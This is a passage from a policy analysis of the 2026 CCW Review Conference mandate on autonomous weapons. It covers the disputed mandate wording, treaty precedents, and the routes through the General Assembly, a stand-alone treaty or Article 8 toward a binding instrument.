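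Løvold says Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", while Thöni told reporters only that some delegations objected to it. Yeni Şafak, relying on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the replacement as "develop", probably because the French verb "élaborer" can mean either "elaborate" or "develop". ABC Color's Spanish-language report *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) nevertheless says the parties agreed to open formal negotiations, which describes the task reasonably well but not the agreed wording.

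The verb probably matters less than the argument over it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which led to a binding treaty that the Assembly adopted in 2024. But the cybercrime mandate called for a convention, while the new CCW mandate calls only for an "instrument", which could also be a political declaration.

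The CCW's history shows that an open mandate can lead to a treaty. In 2002 the parties told an expert group to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war without settling its legal status. They adopted it a year later as Protocol V, which is binding. In 2007 they gave another group a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions, but those talks ended in 2011 without agreement. In both cases, what the major military powers would accept mattered more than the mandate's wording, although in 2011 supporters of a stronger treaty rejected the text on offer.

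The new mandate is a step forward from the 2023 one because the group now has to write an instrument, rather than only formulate elements that might go into one. Russia had wanted a forum for discussion and India had wanted more time to deliberate, so both accepted something more ambitious than they had asked for. The United States gave up less, since its delegate had already spoken in September of "the elaboration of an instrument".

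Opponents of a treaty can still block it at several points. The group needs consensus on the instrument's text, and presumably on any recommendation about its legal status. The parties would then have to adopt a protocol by consensus at a later meeting. Løvold warns that this leaves the outcome vulnerable to further delaying tactics. A government could help weaken the text for two years and still refuse to make it binding.

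Leaving the status open until the end may make governments more willing to accept obligations, because they can first see exactly what those would be. But until the status is settled, a cautious government is likely to treat every sentence as if it might become law. In September, delegations did this even with recommendations in a non-binding text.

### Whether states can reopen the September text

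The GGE had recommended that the conference consider and endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". It is unclear whether the parties endorsed them. Løvold describes the planned instrument as having "no clear content", which suggests that the mandate does not tie the group closely to the elements.

Even an endorsement in the recommended form would allow states to reopen the provisions they deleted in September. Switzerland told the preparatory meeting that the missing provisions should remain under consideration as states turn the elements into an instrument. France listed four subjects for further work: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its mission parameters, the technical details of testing, and accountability in practice.

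The provision on reviews of modified systems may have the best chance of returning. The United States opposed it on 3 September, but a week later listed when and how to conduct such reviews among the subjects on which the group needed more time. Predictability is on neither the French nor the American list, although the ICRC still wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

Opponents can also reopen provisions. A government that accepted "control and human judgement" to get a report in September could try to weaken that phrase when it is being considered for a binding protocol. Supporters would be wise to treat the elements as a minimum and defend them before asking for more.

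### Reactions and the missed deadline

Thöni and Nakamitsu both called the outcome a "significant achievement". Thöni said it showed that diplomacy could still produce concrete results in a deeply divided world, according to ABC Color. He expected it to become clear over the next two years which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate. Nakamitsu was more guarded and described the outcome as a glass half full or half empty. She said the path to a binding instrument was still open and urged states to make it as strong as possible.

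The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that postponing a binding instrument puts civilians at risk, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, was harsher, complaining that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. His complaint understates the mandate, which requires the group to produce an instrument, but he has reason to doubt that the group will do so.

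The UN and the ICRC judged the outcome against different standards, so both assessments can be right. Nakamitsu and Thöni could compare it with no mandate at all, which seemed likely until the last night. The ICRC and the campaigners compared it with what they think civilians need.

The outcome also meant that states would miss the deadline set by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. In October 2023, he and the ICRC's president called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). CNA describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, which is much closer to what he was asking for by the end. At the preparatory meeting, Nakamitsu said that Guterres and the ICRC's president saw the Review Conference as the clearest available path for a decision to move to negotiations.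 States did not adopt the binding negotiating mandate he had asked for either. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to set another date.

### The General Assembly

The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote. In October 2026 its First Committee, in which every UN member can vote, voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to approve a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers. All the opponents except North Korea are parties to the CCW, where any one of them can block a decision.

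The number of supporters has barely changed. The committee's first resolution on the subject received 164 votes in favour in 2023, and the 2025 resolution received 156, according to Stop Killer Robots. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but has since moved away from that position. The Assembly has used these resolutions to request reports and hold consultations, including two days in New York in May 2025, but it has not convened a negotiating conference.

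The closest precedent is probably the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to three. The vote saved the text, but Russia and India abstained and have never joined. The United States signed but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify, and China joined only in 2020.

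A treaty negotiated through the Assembly could also set rules for police and border forces, which the CCW cannot do. It could include the ban on weapons that target people, and neither Russia nor the United States could veto that ban in the Assembly.

But the 163 votes overstate the support for this route, because a state can vote for negotiations in general and still want them held in Geneva. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September but warned against moving the talks outside the convention. India warned against parallel sets of rules. The new mandate gives such governments a reason to wait until 2028. In 2023, Stop Killer Robots argued that supporters of a long CCW mandate hoped it would hold back work in the General Assembly. The coalition could not prove this motive, but the new mandate may well hold back that work.

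### A stand-alone treaty

Willing states could also negotiate outside the UN. After the CCW had only restricted anti-personnel mines, Canada invited governments in October 1996 to negotiate separately, and they adopted a complete ban in September 1997. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations. In February 2007, 46 states committed themselves to a treaty, which they and others adopted in May 2008. The joint statement on autonomous weapons in the November 2025 working paper had similar support, from 44 states, but they promised much less.

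This is probably the fastest way to a strong text, because governments that oppose a ban tend to stay away. But the treaty would not bind the major military powers. Supporters answer that such a treaty affects outsiders too, by discouraging banks, manufacturers and allies from involvement with the weapon. The United States never joined the mine treaty, yet it used almost no anti-personnel mines for decades afterwards. The pressure is weaker in a major war. The United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

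Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than mines. Investigators can photograph a mine or an unexploded bomblet and show that somebody used it, but the remains of a drone may not reveal whether a person or the software chose the target. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in an attack. A state outside the treaty could therefore deny using a prohibited weapon, and a member could quietly enable the prohibited functions in a software update. The treaty would still bind the armed forces of its members, which might include several European states with advanced arms industries.

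Singapore and South Korea both argue that rules on autonomous weapons will be effective only if the major military states take part. A treaty without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would indeed leave out many of the likely users. But requiring their participation would give those governments a veto over everyone else's obligations. France and Brazil can each restrict their own forces, and may have good reasons to do so even if Russia never follows.

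### Article 8 of the convention

Article 8, which allows a majority of parties to call a negotiating conference, looks like a middle way. Any resulting protocol would belong to the CCW, and every state could attend the negotiations, including the military powers. Stop Killer Robots (2026) recommended this option in August for the situation that supporters now face. In September, Panama suggested exploring it and said that a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had mentioned it.

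Supporters of this route rarely mention that Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so opponents would argue that a majority can call the conference but cannot adopt its text. Supporters could reply that each conference sets its own rules of procedure. If supporters lost that argument, Russia or the United States could attend and block the protocol, as either could in the GGE.

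If supporters won on the question of voting, they could adopt a protocol by majority vote, but opponents would probably refuse to accept it. The protocol would then be much like a stand-alone treaty within the CCW. It could still be useful, because it would have regular meetings that opponents could attend and an established process for joining later. Supporters would need to settle the voting question before asking the Secretary-General to call a conference.
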